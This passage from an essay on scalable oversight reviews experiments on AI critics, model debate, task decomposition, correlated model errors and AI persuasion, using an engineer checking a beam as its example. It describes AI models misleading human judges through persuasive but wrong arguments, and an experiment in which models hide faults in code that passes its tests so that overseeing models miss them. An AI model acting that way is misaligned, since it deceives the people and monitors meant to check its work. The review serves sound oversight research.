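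Experiments by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that an AI critic should show its evidence but not its verdict. They asked crowd workers to check sentences written by an AI model, with help from an AI fact-checker. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, some workers saw only its search results and quotations. When its hidden verdict was right, these workers judged 79.3% of the sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than workers without help (64.0% against 61.5%).

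Other workers also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict. They did better still when the fact-checker was right, reaching 86%, but significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong, despite repeated warnings in the instructions that it could mislead them. The engineer should therefore ask her critic for a clause or a test report before asking whether the beam is safe.

The benefit disappeared as the workers gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and seeing the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult ones. Seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were with no help. A firm that introduces a critic should keep measuring whether it helps as its reviewers improve.

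### A debate in front of a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the design case, one model would argue that the web is stable and the other that it will buckle, and each would answer the other's points over several rounds.

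The first model's answer might depend on laboratory tests having covered webs this thin, and the second model's rebuttal might be that the thinnest specimen was twice as thick. The debate would then give the engineer a question she can answer by reading the test report, even though she could not answer the original one. But if the debate ends in rival claims about how two forms of buckling interact, she is no better off than Hardwig's layman, who can raise objections but cannot judge the replies.

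Early tests of debate between AI models gave encouraging results under special conditions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates helped judges who could not see the text being debated. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. These judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task when the adviser argued for a randomly assigned side. But judges who could see everything the debaters saw did not consistently do better with debate than without help.

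*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the similar criticism that most favourable findings come from experiments that hid reference material from the judge. The engineer has all the drawings and calculations but lacks knowledge of the method, so these results provide little evidence about her situation.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people who lacked knowledge of the subject rather than access to documents. The 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half started with a wrong belief about the topic. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated each claim in three turns of up to 100 words. Reading the debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser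 that had to defend an assigned answer, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

Debate clearly corrected some wrong beliefs, but its judges were right only 57.6% of the time, and guessing would have been right 50% of the time. That is too unreliable for approving a beam. The final scores in the two groups also differ by only nine points, which could easily be chance with about 100 people in each group.

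Accuracy after the debate was higher, at 65.3%, when Carro and colleagues combined several people's separate judgements and gave more weight to the more confident ones. Letting the judges discuss the question with each other did not improve accuracy. A firm that uses debates should therefore have several engineers decide separately before they talk.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an engineer who has to accept or reject one model's answer is in the same position as the people in these experiments who have a single adviser. But in most of the experiments, the adviser defends a wrong answer half the time. A good engineering model would be wrong much less often, so the engineer would lose less by following it, and a debate would have fewer errors to correct.

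Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90%. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant.

### Breaking the problem into parts

A model can also divide the question of whether the beam is safe into smaller ones:

1. Does the calculation start from the load in the specification?
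2. Is the largest bending moment 360 kilonewton-metres?
3. Has anyone tested the stability formula on webs this thin?
4. How large a dent does the formula allow for?
5. Is the web still stable when bending and shear act together?

She can answer the first two herself. The third and fourth may need a library search, and the fifth may need the specialist. Even if she cannot finish the list, she can now ask the specialist a precise question instead of handing over the whole design.

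The fifth question is easy to leave out. A web can pass separate checks for bending and shear and still buckle when both act at once. Correct answers to all the parts therefore prove that the beam is safe only if somebody has also checked that the parts cover the whole problem.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini split questions it was unsure about into subtasks and leave the subtasks it was least confident about to people. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on searching for facts, 25 on understanding long stories and 18 on very hard exam questions, but did not rise on detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the deception subtasks were about the topic of a conversation instead of whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. The test had only 191 questions in total, so the figure for each type is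 rough.

### When people start to make the model's mistakes

In a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (October 2026) collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Without help, the most common answer in groups of three people was right 62.5% of the time. Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, but often on different questions, which these averages don't show. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or Sonnet would have been right 78% of the time.

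Shi and colleagues then tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, in random order. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into subtasks and suggested answers to some of them.

| Help | Accuracy on all questions | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
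| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. These figures imply that the correlation between people's errors and the model's rose from about 0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, so the errors of people with help were about as similar to the model's as another model's errors would be.

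This tradeoff is bad for the thin-webbed beam, because accepting a dangerous design is far worse than rejecting a sound one. The same pattern appeared when people judged AI agents' plans. With help, they recognised more of the safe plans, but their accuracy on the unsafe ones fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet and to 84.9% with Gemini.

When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another of its three answers was right, people rarely chose the right one. Of those who picked a listed answer, only 11% chose correctly in a test on deception, and 16% in a test on emotional and social judgement. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, which left people little to work out for themselves.

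Shi and colleagues did not assign people to groups at random, so differences between the people in each group may explain some of the change. They also did not test help that shows only evidence, which is the kind that worked in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

If a firm sends a specialist only the designs that the model is unsure about, the specialist never sees the mistakes that the model is confident in. The Sleipner A software, similarly, never flagged the walls that failed. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, this division of work gave the right answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, but the gain was only 0.4 points across Xu and colleagues' wider range of questions. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of models, types of help and measures of confidence, and the results averaged 0.3 points below whichever of the human or the AI did better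 alone.

### Why a second model is not an independent check

Suppose that each of two models misses a given kind of flaw 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If their misses have a correlation of ρ and each has a probability p of missing the flaw, the chance that both do is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With a correlation of 0.6, this gives 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 6.4%.

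The engineer most needs the second model when the first has missed a flaw. If each model misses 10% of flaws and both miss 6.4% of them, the second would miss 64% of the flaws that got past the first. It would catch only 36% of those, although it catches 90% of flaws overall.

| Correlation | Both miss the flaw | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
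| 0.41 (unaided people and a model) | 4.7% | 53% |
| 0.60 (Sonnet and Gemini) | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The middle two correlations come from Shi and colleagues' questions, which the models got wrong about a third of the time. The correlation on buckling problems could be higher or lower.

Software engineers encountered the problem of shared errors long before language models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without consulting each other. They ran every version on a million test cases. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases, far more than if the failures had been independent, because some cases were hard for many of the students.

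Language models also tend to fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or basic design, and when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve, and that models used as judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. A firm that upgrades both its design model and its critic may therefore see fewer errors, but the critic may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

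A critic from another developer is better than a second copy of the same model, but Sonnet and Gemini already come from different developers. A different kind of check, such as a load test or a specialist's separate verdict, should help more.

### Models that persuade too well

An AI critic or debater may win an argument by being more persuasive, even if it is wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On UK policy, the AI models shifted people's opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters chose the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

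AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI models wrote 294 words per reply on average and the debaters 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. An engineer could set a similar limit, such as one claim and one source per message, and check each claim before asking for the next. Her own knowledge would protect her only partly, since AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

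How persuasive models affect the reliability of debate depends on whether the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also supports the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, although its questions were subjective.

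Carro and colleagues found weak evidence against the idea that discussion helps AI judges settle on correct answers. When three copies of the same AI judge discussed a question, an outvoted copy gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. On panels of different models, outvoted judges gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. People can often look up a debater's claim about a plate or a test, so debaters' claims are easier to check in engineering than in politics.

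### Whether the results carry over to engineering

None of these experiments tested engineers. Most of the participants were crowd workers, and many of the questions came from quizzes and reading tests. The closest evidence from professionals is the medical trial described earlier, in which warnings based on other models' judgements raised physicians' scores. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using these methods in production.

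The engineer knows more about her subject than a crowd worker does, and she has more time. But a multiple-choice question includes the right answer among its options, while the flaw in a design may be something that neither she nor any of the models has mentioned.

The operator would also need two or three minutes just to read a 600-word debate like those in Carro and colleagues' experiment, before checking any of its claims. The process engineer could use a critic or a debate much more safely when she prepares his charts and procedures.

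One test resembles the search for a hidden flaw in a design. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had AI models try to hide a fault in a computer program that still passed its original tests, while other models tried to find it. They estimated that a weaker model would succeed in overseeing a much stronger one in 10% of cases, if the gap between them was such that a direct comparison of answers would favour the stronger model about ten times in 11.

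The estimate for debates was 51.7%, but a random choice would succeed half the time. Both figures are extrapolated from fitted curves, and no human reviewer took part. The stronger models were better at hiding faults mainly because more of their altered programs worked as intended, not because the faults were harder to spot.

An engineering firm could run its own sandwiching test. It would collect designs that others have already tested to failure, including some with known flaws, and ask engineers who do not know the relevant method to review them with and without AI help. To detect a rise in the share of flaws caught from 30% to 50%, the firm would need about 90 reviews of flawed designs with AI help and about 90 without, and more if the same few engineers did all the reviews.

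This kind of test can only use designs whose flaws somebody already knows. If the thin-webbed beam could fail in a way that nobody has seen, good results on older designs would not show that the critic or the engineer would notice the flaw.
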